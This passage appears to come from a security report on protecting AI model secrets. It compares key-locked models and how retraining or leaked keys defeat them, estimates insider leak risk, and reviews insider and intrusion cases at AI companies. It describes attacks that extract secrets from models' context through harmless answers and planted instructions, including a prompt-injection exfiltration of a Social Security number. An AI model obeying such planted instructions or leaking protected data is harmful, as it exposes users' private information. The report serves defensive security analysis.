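AdaLoc should be harder to defeat this way because it removes weights rather than hiding what they can do. Wang and colleagues aim for something close to the standard tier. Their adversary has the locked weights, knows the architecture, has a limited amount of suitable data, and may retrain the model or add components to it. They don't state that the adversary knows how the owner chose the key. This probably matters little, because the locked model has zeros in place of the missing weights, so a thief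 can see which weights are missing but not their values.

Wang and colleagues argue that recovering those values is computationally infeasible, and cite an estimate that a supercomputer might need millions of years. But a thief could use any values that make the model work. AdaLoc's method of updating a model relies on the finding that training this 5% alone can match training the whole network. A thief with enough data could try to train the same 5%, although they would start from zeros, whereas an authorised user starts from a working model. The strength of the protection therefore depends on how much data the thief has.

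The mathematical argument gives an upper limit on how much the network's output can vary. Locking 5% of the weights in each layer multiplies the main part of that limit by at most 0.95 per layer, or at most about 0.54 (0.95^12) across 12 layers. A model whose output varied about half as much might still be useful, so the evidence that locked models are useless comes from the experiments. The argument also doesn't cover what happens after a thief retrains the model.

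Tiered Language Models are designed to resist a standard adversary who has all the weights, because the developer publishes them. El Feghali and colleagues tested the lock on a model whose keyed arrangement had memorised biographies of 400 invented people. An attacker without the key retrained the public version on half of the biographies for 100 passes. The attacker recovered nothing from the other half, and did no better than with a model that had never been trained on the biographies.

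El Feghali and colleagues contrast this with the password-locked models, where a modest share of the private data was enough to defeat the lock. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an attacker can't infer one invented person's salary from another's, whereas the parts of a skill are connected. Retraining Wrenfield's model on half of a virology course might well improve its performance on the other half. To test a lock on a skill, researchers would need to compare how much training restores the hidden skill with how much teaches it to a model that never had it. El Feghali and colleagues ran their attacks only on the biographies, not on the hidden languages or the hidden ability to follow instructions.

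El Feghali and colleagues did find that the lock leaves traces, because many of the movable weights were smaller than the others after the private training. A simple detector that looked for small weights achieved an F1 score of about 54%, where 100% would mean finding every movable unit with no false identifications. Knowing which units move doesn't reveal how they pair up, and the number of possible pairings is enormous. But the researchers acknowledge that a stronger attack could use the traces to narrow the search, and they offer no cryptographic proof that the lock is secure.

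LOCKET was not designed for this kind of theft. Shaaban and Elmahallawy argue that someone with the model's weights can't work out the key from them. But their threat model excludes access to the adapters, and a thief who had those could load the revealing adapter without the key.

### When the key leaks

All four locks fail under full disclosure. For SpanKey, Yan tested an attacker who had the table and knew the other settings. A single random combination of the table's rows gave 99.2% accuracy on the digits. Hundreds of attempts to find a better key raised accuracy to at most 99.3%, because the network had learned to accept every key the table could produce.

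A partial leak may be less serious. El Feghali and colleagues gave an attacker random portions of the list of swaps. The attacker recovered almost none of the biographies until it had more than 90% of the list, after which accuracy rose steeply. A former employee who remembered half the swaps would have gained almost nothing. However, an attacker who already had most of the list might be able to tell whether each new guess helped, as hill-climbing attacks on biometric systems do using the match score. El Feghali and colleagues didn't test this kind of structured search.

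Separate keys can also limit the damage. Shaaban and Elmahallawy trained one model with three revealing adapters, for court documents, restaurant and business reviews, and company emails, each with its own key. An attacker who tried to pick names in the court documents succeeded 29.4% of the time with the right key, 7.7% with the key for the reviews, and 11.7% with no valid key, so stealing the wrong key was no better than having none. El Feghali and colleagues tried a hierarchy of three keys, in which each higher level includes the capabilities below it. Losing the lowest key would expose only one capability, but a user at the top level must have all three keys.

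Shaaban and Elmahallawy treat a stolen LOCKET key like any other stolen credential. The thief can use the revealing adapter until someone revokes the key. They exclude authorised insiders from their threat model. A hospital clerk who looks up a neighbour's illness, for example, could send exactly the same prompt as a colleague who needs the information for work.

That exclusion is reasonable for a mechanism that checks only a key, but it leaves a large gap for an operator worried about staff. The key belongs to an adapter or a group of users, so it doesn't identify the person who used it. The hospital would need individual logins and records of who asked for what, neither of which depends on LOCKET.

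AdaLoc has a similar gap. Wang and colleagues expect secure hardware or a similar trusted system to store and release the key, and they exclude attacks that break that hardware. If Wrenfield used AdaLoc, an administrator with permission to release keys wouldn't have to break the hardware to get the key.

The server that runs a locked model gives insiders another opportunity, because it has to unlock the model to answer a vetted virologist. El Feghali and colleagues' current software does this by physically moving the weights into their keyed arrangement. Someone who copied the server's memory at that moment would have an unlocked model without needing the list of swaps. AdaLoc has the same weakness once the missing weights are back in place. These locks are therefore more useful against someone who steals a stored copy than against someone who controls the running server.

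### What replacing the key can fix

Revocation takes very different amounts of work in the four designs. Shaaban and Elmahallawy describe a revocation procedure for LOCKET, and the other rows of this table follow from how the locks work.

| Design | What replacing the key requires | Effect on someone who has the old key but no copy of the model | Effect on someone who also copied the model |
|---|---|---|---|
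| LOCKET | Replace the key's entry in the vocabulary and retrain the small router | The old key stops working on the operator's server | None, if the copy includes the revealing adapter |
| Tiered Language Models | Probably pretrain and publish a new model | None, if the old weights are still available to download | None |
| SpanKey | Choose a new table and retrain the network to accept it | The old key stops working on the operator's server | None |
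| AdaLoc | Train new values for the weights in the key | The old key won't unlock later updates | The old version still works, but later updates need the new key |

LOCKET is the easiest to repair. The operator doesn't have to retrain the base model or either adapter, and the router is about the size of one adapter. But everyone who shares the old key needs a new one, so the hospital would have to distribute the replacement without giving it to the person who leaked the first.

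Yan recommends changing SpanKey's keys and settings periodically. This would make stolen information about the table less useful on a live service, but it wouldn't affect the attack with 50 labelled images, because that attacker never uses the table.

With AdaLoc, customers keep the same locked model through every update. This makes updates convenient but can make a leak worse, because anyone who leaks the newest key file unlocks the newest version on every copy in circulation. The owner can refuse to send future keys to a customer it no longer trusts, but it can't stop that customer from using the version they have already unlocked.

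With Tiered Language Models, the developer can't pick a new list of swaps after training. El Feghali and colleagues applied random swaps to about 5% of the weights in Qwen3-8B, an ordinary model not trained for them, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. A new list has to be part of pretraining, and even after the developer trains a new model, anyone who downloaded the old weights can still unlock them with the old key.

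This reverses Wrenfield's current position, in which it can easily replace a leaked key but not stolen weights. If Wrenfield published a tiered model instead, it would no longer have to worry about weight theft, but the leak of a key file smaller than a photograph would permanently release the virology. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether Wrenfield can guard a small key better than its weights. The key would be easier to keep off most servers, but much easier for an insider to carry out of the building.

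## Should a secret that insiders hold be treated as already compromised?

A lock built into a model replaces one secret with another that someone on the staff has to hold. At Wrenfield, about 200 people know how the safeguards work, and some of them leave every year. Wrenfield has never seen evidence of a leak, but its security team still has to decide whether to act as if one has happened.

### Two meanings of "compromised"

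Wrenfield can design, build and test its system as if the adversary already knew a secret, and check what protection is left. It doesn't replace the secret, and staff keep guarding it. In the full-disclosure tier of the biometric standard, the adversary is also assumed to know a scheme's key.

Wrenfield can also treat a secret as compromised. It then replaces the secret, stops relying on the old one and looks for damage, as it would after a confirmed leak.

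Suppose a safeguards engineer resigns. She knows the classifier threshold, and she once saw the capability key. If Wrenfield assumed from the start that the threshold was compromised, it has already tested the classifier against people who know the threshold, so her leaving with that knowledge changes nothing. But Wrenfield should treat the capability key as compromised and replace it that afternoon.

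The two policies have very different consequences for the model's weights. If Wrenfield handled its weights as compromised, it would have to assume that strangers were already running the model without safeguards. It would then have little reason to pay for classifiers on its own service, because anyone it blocked could go elsewhere. If it instead presumed the weights compromised in design, it would only have to consider what a thief could do with them, and the answer might affect which capabilities it trains into its next model.

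### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Assume that each person who holds a secret has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, and that one person's chance doesn't depend on anyone else's. The chance that none of n holders leaks it is 0.999^n, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999^n.

The 0.1% figure is assumed, not measured. The second column of the table gives the result if holders are independent. The other two columns drop that assumption but keep each person's chance at 0.1%.

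| Holders | Chance of a leak in a year if holders are independent | If everyone leaks together or nobody does | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 200 | 18% | 0.1% | 20% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 0.1% | 100% |

Holders would leak together if, for example, they all kept the secret on one shared server and it could get out only through a break-in there. The highest figure applies when leaks overlap as little as possible, as would happen if a spy approached employees one at a time and stopped as soon as someone agreed.

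As long as each person's own chance of leaking stays at 0.1%, dependence between holders can greatly lower the overall chance of a leak but can't raise it much. However, events that affect many holders at once may also change each person's chance. If a round of redundancies raised everyone's chance to 1% for a year, the chance of a leak among 200 holders would be 87%. People may also guard a secret less carefully when hundreds of colleagues know it, although more colleagues might also notice something odd and report it.

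The assumed rate matters even more. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) modelled how long large groups could keep a conspiracy secret. According to The Correspondent's *How long does it take for a conspiracy to come out*, Grimes calculated the odds of someone revealing the secret as four in a million each year. If that is the chance for each holder, 2,000 holders have a 0.8% chance of a leak in a year, rather than 86%.

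There are good reasons not to rely on that figure either. PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) include objections to both Grimes's equations and the values he put into them. Conspiracies also differ from trade secrets, because someone who exposes a conspiracy usually wants the public to know, while an engineer who sells a classifier threshold wants nobody to find out. Any rate based on known exposures will therefore miss secret sales.

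Wrenfield therefore can't use the formula to work out how likely a leak is. It can still use the formula for comparisons, because when the risk is small, cutting the number of holders by 90% cuts the risk by about 90%, whatever the true rate.

The risk of a leak grows with time as it does with the number of holders. If each holder has a 0.1% chance of leaking the secret each year, 200 holders have a 63% chance of at least one leak over five years. This assumes that people who leave forget the secret. If 40 of the 200 leave each year, new staff replace them, and the leavers remain as likely to talk as before, the chance rises to 75%.

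More people may also know Wrenfield's secret than the company thinks. If a coding assistant can read all of a company's code, it may repeat parts of that code to employees who aren't allowed to see them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat reveal source code and access keys from private projects. A list of people with permission to open a file would not include anyone who learned its contents this way.

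### Can weak attackers reach what staff know?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how attackers might obtain "algorithmic insights", RAND's term for the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. These include unpublished training methods and ways to run a finished model more efficiently.

Twenty experts gave judgements, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten separately, and eight experts gave 45-minute interviews. The study identified 44 attack vectors, or routes to an insight, of which 38 came from RAND's earlier work on model weights. The other six were new, and most of them exist because people can see, hear and remember an insight. They include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, learning from former employees, and drawing a researcher into a friendly conversation that leads to the secret.

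The experts rated several routes as feasible even for OC1, RAND's weakest grade of attacker. These included former employees, social engineering (tricking staff into helping), exposed passwords, badly configured systems and tampering with outside software that the company uses. According to the study, these routes work mainly because the defender makes mistakes, so the attacker needs little technical skill.

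This finding shows that a cheap attack may be able to obtain a secret held in people's heads, but not how often such attacks succeed. The experts answered yes or no for each route, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale, so a high score means many experts thought the route could work. Only one of the 20 experts specialised in AI research. The study refers readers to an appendix for its full scores, but that appendix covers compartmentalisation and doesn't contain them.

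Valuable insights can be very small. Workshop participants pointed out that the attention mechanism, the idea behind most modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. A company therefore can't rely on size to protect its training methods. Size does give model weights some protection, because a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and monitoring software has a reasonable chance of noticing a transfer that large.

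RAND's main answer is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people hold any part and very few hold the whole. In one example from the study, a data researcher needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different kinds of data. The team that owns the recipe gives her only a summary of that relationship, so an attacker who takes over her account gets the summary but not the recipe.

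Suppose Wrenfield divides a training method into ten parts, each known to a different group of 20 people. There are still 200 holders, so the leak formula still gives an 18% chance that some part leaks in a year. But the chance that a given part leaks is only 2%, and an adversary who wants the whole method needs all ten parts.

If the ten leaks were independent, the chance of all of them happening in one year would be about 1 in 10^17. The real chance is much higher, because a single administrator who can open every part, or a single break-in at a server that stores them all, is far more likely than ten separate betrayals. Compartmentalisation works only to the extent that the parts are separate, so Wrenfield would gain more by looking for people and machines with access to more than one part than by adding an eleventh.

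### Secrets that leak through harmless answers

Outsiders may learn some secrets without help from staff. A model's context is the text available to it when it answers, including any hidden instructions. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar et al., 2026) investigates whether a secret in the context affects unrelated answers.

Researchers gave eight commercial models a random number and told them never to reveal it. All eight refused direct requests for it in 160 attempts. The researchers then asked for harmless things, such as a list of four-digit numbers, and trained small language models to guess the secret from the answers.

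The best attacks recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus and 44% from Gemini. With eight-digit secrets, they guessed 41% of individual digits correctly on Gemini, compared with 10% by chance. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano revealed nothing measurable at four digits or more.

Fairoze and colleagues think the leak comes from the model's effort to keep the secret. Suppose a model is protecting the number 47, and a customer asks it for 1,000 random two-digit numbers from 00 to 99. If the model chose every number equally often, 47 would appear about ten times. If it never appears, that strongly suggests 47 is the secret. Real models also favour some numbers for other reasons, so an attacker first has to learn how each model behaves. They can do this on their own account by giving the model secrets they already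 know.

Two of the experiments support this explanation. In one, the context contained several numbers, and the researchers could recover only the one the model had been told to protect. In the other, they varied the wording of the instruction. On Opus, the share of digits recovered rose from about 5% with a short instruction, which is no better than guessing, to 64% with a long and emphatic one. An engineer who responded to a suspected leak by writing a sterner instruction could therefore make it worse. The effect varied between models, and Gemini leaked strongly whatever the wording.

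These results apply to a secret in a model's context only when the outsider knows how long the secret is and the instruction identifies the value that the model should protect. The study didn't test free text, so it doesn't show that someone could reconstruct Wrenfield's page of hidden instructions from harmless answers.

Another of their experiments comes closer to that case. They gave Opus a random selection of facts about a user, such as a health condition, and asked it to do routine writing tasks. A trained model then used the results to predict which facts had been in the context. It flagged 64% of the facts that were there, but also 32% of those that weren't. That is better than guessing but far less reliable than reading the text, and the experiment covered only one user's profile. By analogy, an outsider might get some evidence about whether Wrenfield's instructions mention a particular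 topic.

An attacker who can plant instructions has a stronger method. Fairoze and colleagues put a nine-digit US Social Security number in the files of a simulated personal assistant, then planted instructions telling it to write each digit as a number of exclamation marks. Neither model they tested revealed the number when asked directly, but the planted instructions let them recover all of it in 52 of 70 trials on Opus and 29 of 70 on Gemini.

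The remedy for Wrenfield's capability key is to have the server check it without showing it to the model, since a secret that never enters the context can't affect the answers. This doesn't work for hidden instructions because the model has to read them.

### The case for presuming compromise

A company usually can't tell whether a secret has leaked, because copying a file leaves the original in place and remembering a number leaves no trace. Wrenfield's clean record is therefore weak evidence that its secrets are safe. The record would look much the same if a former engineer had told a friend about the classifier's weak points.

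Relying on secrecy can also hide faults that the designer could have fixed. In their survey, Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel discuss two methods of protecting face data whose designers reported no false acceptances and so saw no need to test a dictionary attack, in which someone tries many other people's faces. That result probably depended heavily on random values specific to each user, and Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel warn that it might not hold if those values leaked. Because the designers had measured the methods and their secrets together, they couldn't say how much protection would remain without the secrets.

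The presumption also costs much less than the failures it might prevent. Suppose Wrenfield spends $200,000 a year on testing its safeguards against people who know the design, and a serious failure would cost $20 million. At the assumed rate, 200 holders have an 18% chance of a leak each year. If one leak in ten led to a serious failure, and testing prevented all of those failures, it would avoid an average of $360,000 a year in losses.

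This calculation depends heavily on the leak rate. At four in a million, the same testing would save only about $1,600 a year. But the tests would also help to stop people who don't already know the design. Outsiders can sometimes work out the threshold and the hidden instructions for themselves, so Wrenfield benefits even if all its staff are loyal.

### The case for continuing to rely on secrecy

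Even an imperfect secret can make an attack harder. Suppose an outsider needs 5,000 requests to find a subject that Wrenfield's classifier handles badly, while someone with a former engineer's notes needs 50. If Wrenfield investigates any account that triggers the classifier 500 times, it will probably catch the first attacker and miss the second. The secret is useful here, although it wouldn't stop a determined group forever.

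A secret can also leak to one person without reaching everyone else. If a crime syndicate buys the engineer's notes, Wrenfield's other 100,000 customers still don't have them. Treating the notes as public would exaggerate the damage, and publishing them would give an advantage to many people who would never have paid for it.

Some secrets are valuable mainly because they give their holder a temporary lead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If Wrenfield has a method that halves its training costs, a competitor improving at that average pace would need about eight months to catch up. If the method stays secret for those eight months, Wrenfield gets most of the benefit of secrecy, even if it leaks afterward.

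Model weights are the hardest case for presuming that every secret is compromised, because no design keeps them safe after someone has copied them. Every company that sells a model would fail a test that requires systems to survive full disclosure, so the test could not help a security team choose between a good design and a bad one. Key-locked models avoid this problem only by moving the risk to a key.

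Biometrics researchers have run into a similar limit. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel considered an attacker who knows everything about a system and has several protected records of the same face. They doubted that any protection method could perfectly resist that attacker in practice.

Presuming that secrets are already compromised could also make people careless. If managers tell staff that every secret has leaked, an engineer may see little harm in discussing one at a conference. Replacing secrets constantly takes time, and each replacement can break the service or expose the new secret to more people.

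These objections are persuasive against handling every secret as compromised. They are much weaker against designing systems as if every secret were compromised, because Wrenfield can test its classifier against an attacker who knows the threshold and still keep the threshold secret. Only the objection about weights also affects design. Wrenfield's approach should therefore depend on the secret, and in particular on how well Wrenfield could recover if it leaked.

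### Three questions to ask about each secret

Wrenfield can sort its secrets by asking:

1. Can we renew it?
2. Would we notice a leak?
3. What would still protect the system afterwards?

The first question comes from renewability, a requirement for biometric systems. Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel explain that a system can issue a new record for the same face only if it mixes in something from outside the face, such as a random key. A system that always turns a person's face into the same code cannot replace that code. Model secrets also differ in whether they can be replaced.

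No published standard appears to sort model secrets by these questions. The answers below come from reasoning about how each secret works, and nobody has tested them. The table adds a secret that Wrenfield hasn't needed so far, a watermark key. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a company hides in its model's writing so it can recognise the text later, and the key determines the pattern.

| Model secret | Can Wrenfield renew it? | Would it notice a leak? | What still protects the system? |
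|---|---|---|---|
| Access and capability keys | Yes, within minutes | Often, because a thief has to use the key on Wrenfield's servers | Account checks, classifiers and monitoring |
| Classifier threshold | Partly, because a new value will be close to the old one | Probably not | The classifier itself and the model's own refusals |
| Hidden instructions | Partly, because a new version will resemble the old one | Only if someone publishes or quotes them | Every safeguard outside the instructions |
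| Watermark key | Only for new text | Only if forged or stripped text turns up | Records of what the model wrote |
| Weights | No | Possibly, while the copy is leaving | Nothing that Wrenfield controls |
| Training methods | No, but they lose value with time | Rarely | The thief's need for computing power, data and skilled staff |

**Keys should get both treatments.** Wrenfield should replace them on a schedule and whenever someone who could read them leaves. If it replaces a key every month, a thief who copies it on a random day can use it for about 15 days on average. Replacing keys helps only if the thief has lost the access that revealed the key, because someone who can still read the server's memory will copy the next one.

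Wrenfield should also design the system so that a stolen capability key isn't enough on its own. The component that checks the key can also confirm that the request comes from a vetted laboratory's account. A thief would then need the laboratory's login as well, and Wrenfield could trace the misuse to one account and close it.

**Wrenfield should assume the classifier threshold is already compromised, but it doesn't need to change the threshold whenever someone leaves.** Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and a departing engineer knows it. Lowering it to 0.68 would barely hinder her, and lowering it to 0.40 would block many honest customers. Wrenfield would do better to test the classifier against people who know the threshold, then improve it on the subjects where they get past it.

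The classifier's own weights need stronger protection than the threshold, because a copy of them is what lets an attacker practise in private.

**Wrenfield should write its hidden instructions as if customers could read them.** Customers can sometimes extract them just by asking. Leaked instructions can still shape the model's behaviour, because reading a rule such as "refuse requests for weapon designs" doesn't let a customer remove it.

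The instructions should contain nothing that is useful by itself, such as a password, an internal server address or a phrase that switches off a safeguard. The experiments by Fairoze and colleagues strengthen this advice. Wrenfield can replace leaked instructions, but it should do so because the new version works better, not because it expects that version to stay secret.

**A watermark key is worth keeping secret, but Wrenfield should not treat a watermark as proof of authorship.** Someone with the key could edit the model's writing until the pattern disappeared, or add the pattern to text that the model never wrote. A new key would protect later writing but not the old text, which still carries the old pattern.

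This makes a watermark key harder to renew than a password. Wrenfield has to keep the old key to recognise old text, but once the key may have leaked, the pattern no longer shows who wrote that text. Wrenfield can use a different key each month, so that a leak casts doubt on only one month's output. If a court or newspaper asks whether the model wrote a particular passage, Wrenfield should look for the conversation in its records and use the watermark only as supporting evidence.

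Wrenfield should not claim that its system can survive the theft of the weights, because it can't recall a stolen copy and the thief's main obstacle would be finding enough suitable hardware. Wrenfield should therefore focus mostly on preventing theft, starting by reducing the number of people and machines that can read the weights.

Imagining the theft before training a model is still worthwhile, because Wrenfield's managers can then leave out knowledge they couldn't accept a foreign government having. They should treat the weights as compromised only when they have evidence, such as a large transfer to an unknown server. They could then warn governments and anyone else at risk, which is more useful than changing passwords.

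**Wrenfield should assume that its training methods will leak eventually, and plan for how long it needs them to stay secret.** It can't replace a method that its researchers remember, and a leak would be hard to recognise, because a competitor whose next model improves in the same way may have stolen the idea or come up with it independently.

How much protection remains depends on the method. A more efficient way to train a large model from scratch has little direct use for someone without thousands of chips, though they could sell it to someone who has them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that methods for improving a finished model can be much cheaper to use. A small team might apply one to a model that anyone can download and gain a dangerous capability without breaking into Wrenfield. Wrenfield should share these methods with the fewest people, even if they look less impressive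 than the ones that cost millions of dollars to use.

Restricting knowledge in this way slows research. The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about measures that would make collaboration harder. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strict security would be expensive, but they differed over whether a particular company's secrets justified the expense. Wrenfield can decide this separately for each method by comparing the months of advantage it expects to keep with the research time it expects to lose.

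## What do the known insider cases at AI companies show?

AI companies have lost secrets through their own staff and through outsiders who got into staff accounts. The publicly known cases mostly involve documents and conversations that many employees could reach. None includes public evidence that an employee copied a leading model's weights. The evidence ranges from a jury's verdict to a start-up's claim about its own hack, so some cases are much better established than others.

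### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models. His job gave him access to confidential information about the chips, the software that coordinated them and the models they supported. The March 2024 indictment, summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, alleged that Ding copied this material to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

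Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files, and a later indictment raised the figure to more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The trade secrets described Google's custom AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. They would help a competitor build the computers that train a model, but they didn't include a finished model.

Google had software to stop confidential data from leaving its network. Prosecutors alleged that Ding got around it by copying text from Google's files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDFs and uploading those. They also said he let another employee scan his badge at a Google building in December 2023 while he was in China, so that the entry records showed him at work in the United States.

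Google eventually noticed unusual activity and reported it to the authorities, according to *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026). The FBI arrested Ding in March 2024, after he had left Google and more than 21 months after the first upload. He had downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

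Ding's lawyer told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, as Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports. The defence also argued that a large number of Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). That argument didn't persuade the jury, but if it was accurate, many other people had the same opportunity as Ding.

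On 29 January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on 14 counts, seven of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts required proof that he meant to benefit a foreign government, and Judge Vince Chhabria threw them out on 20 August (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Chhabria ruled that the evidence didn't show that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that his actions would benefit China's government (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme in late 2023, after the uploads had ended.

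The theft convictions remain, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, as Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

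### Xuechen Li at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has sued its former engineer Xuechen Li. SC Media's *What the recent xAI case taught us about insider risk* summarises the claim. Li allegedly used his normal access to download confidential material about Grok, xAI's language model, and then deleted logs to hide it. The article is a commentary on insider risk, and it doesn't date the download or explain how xAI discovered it.

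xAI also sued OpenAI, arguing that it had induced xAI's staff to steal trade secrets while it was hiring them. Judge Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 because xAI had shown only that eight employees left for OpenAI at around the same time. She has since dismissed an amended version and barred xAI from amending it again, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. She found that asking Li about his past projects was a routine part of hiring. Her ruling is about OpenAI's conduct, so it doesn't settle whether Li took anything.

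OpenAI and Apple are also in a dispute over employees who change jobs, and each accuses the other of stealing trade secrets. OpenAI alleges that a man who worked there for six months sent dozens of documents about prototypes to his personal phone numbers before he returned to Apple, according to WAM's *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers* (2026). Apple says OpenAI obtained at least 481 of Apple's trade secrets through job candidates and new hires, according to Mekelburg's *Apple alleges OpenAI stole 481 trade secrets, flags hardware chief's role*. OpenAI denies this. The dispute is mainly about hardware, so it provides little evidence about how well either company protects an AI model.

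### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty to secretly recording conversations there, and most of the public account of the case comes from prosecutors.

Alfozan had no permission to attend meetings in the executive conference room where staff found the recorder, according to the complaint described in Yeni Şafak's *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over 'covert recording device'*. But he could enter the room and look up meetings with an internal AI tool. Kikar HaShabbat's *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב* reports that between 17 August and 16 September, he asked the tool where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff and which meetings a particular room had that day.

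On 30 September, OpenAI staff found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of the room's television. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which draws on the Financial Times, says they found it during a routine check. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which filmed Alfozan entering and looking behind the television on 5 October. The same day, security staff found a similar recorder in a bag he had left in another room, along with his wallet and identity card. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

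OpenAI at first seemed to have found the recorder quickly, because investigators believed Alfozan had installed it only two days earlier. But a prosecution filing in November said his computer held recordings of OpenAI meetings from throughout September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. He had allegedly uploaded some of them to Dropbox, made transcripts with AI, and photographed a confidential partnership document. Antena 3 reports a total of more than 160 hours of audio, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and officials of a foreign government.

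OpenAI said it had no sign that anyone had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office*. The statement came soon after the arrest and doesn't cover what people say in meetings, which can include unpublished research and plans for the next model.

Prosecutors have described close contacts between Alfozan and Saudi Arabia, his home country. According to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, a member of the royal family urged him to join a new Saudi AI project, and he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyers dispute what this implies. AFP's *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026) reports that they told the court he had a US citizenship interview in November. They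 have also called him an overly curious tinkerer with no worse intentions.

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. In November they said they were not aware of any evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 24 November, Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" before the court. At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, though having such material doesn't by itself prove theft.

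The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return Alfozan to custody, and a hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. The trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

### Outsiders who saw what staff could see

Some outsiders have reached the same information without getting a job at the company. A Reuters investigation of November 2026, published by The Indian Express, describes three cases.

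In 2023, someone hacked into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, then its most advanced model. OpenAI said the hacker had accessed only Slack channels open to the whole company. This suggests the hacker didn't reach the most restricted systems, but it also means every employee could read whatever the hacker took. Reuters names no suspect and reports no charges.

In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees with the help of an Anthropic model. They say they used those accounts to reach some internal systems, including the "monorepo", the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. OpenAI thanked them for sharing their findings and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. It also said the monorepo doesn't contain all of its code, the critical details of its models or their weights.

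The third case is disputed. In late October 2026, a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included business contact details for some customers and partners and a set of basic user account records. In its reported answer, Anthropic neither confirmed nor expressly denied that Cathedral had reached the Slack channels. Cathedral's chief executive didn't respond to Reuters.

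The group that used Claude Mythos Preview without permission in April 2026 also belongs here, because it drew on an outside evaluator's expertise.

Reuters also spoke to five people familiar with OpenAI's past security practices. They said anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three of the five said it hadn't regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes where researchers test new models. Some staff had complained to senior leaders and the board, and afterward thought that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

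These sources are anonymous, and people who complained about security may remember the worst of it. But parts of OpenAI's reply fit their account of the past. OpenAI said that it has restricted access to sensitive work, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories, and now reviews its internal tools regularly, but it didn't say that it had always done so.

### Where the cases fall on the grid

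The proposed grid describes an adversary by their knowledge of the system and by RAND's figures for people, time and money. The placements below are judgements, because none of the companies has published enough detail to settle them.

| Case | Knowledge tier | Operational capacity | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding at Google | Standard | OC2 | Theft convictions, under appeal |
| Li at xAI | Standard | OC2 | xAI's allegation |
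| Alfozan at OpenAI | Standard | OC2, or OC4 if a state directed him | Criminal charge; he pleaded not guilty |
| 2023 intruder at OpenAI | Naive at first, then partway to standard | Unknown | OpenAI confirmed access to Slack |
| Hacktron AI at OpenAI | Naive at first, then close to standard | OC3 | Hacktron's account; OpenAI thanked the researchers |
| Cathedral Systems at Anthropic | Naive at first, then perhaps partway to standard | Unknown | Anthropic's account of the data is narrower |
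| Claude Mythos Preview group | Between naive and standard | OC2 or OC3 | Bloomberg's report; Anthropic was investigating |

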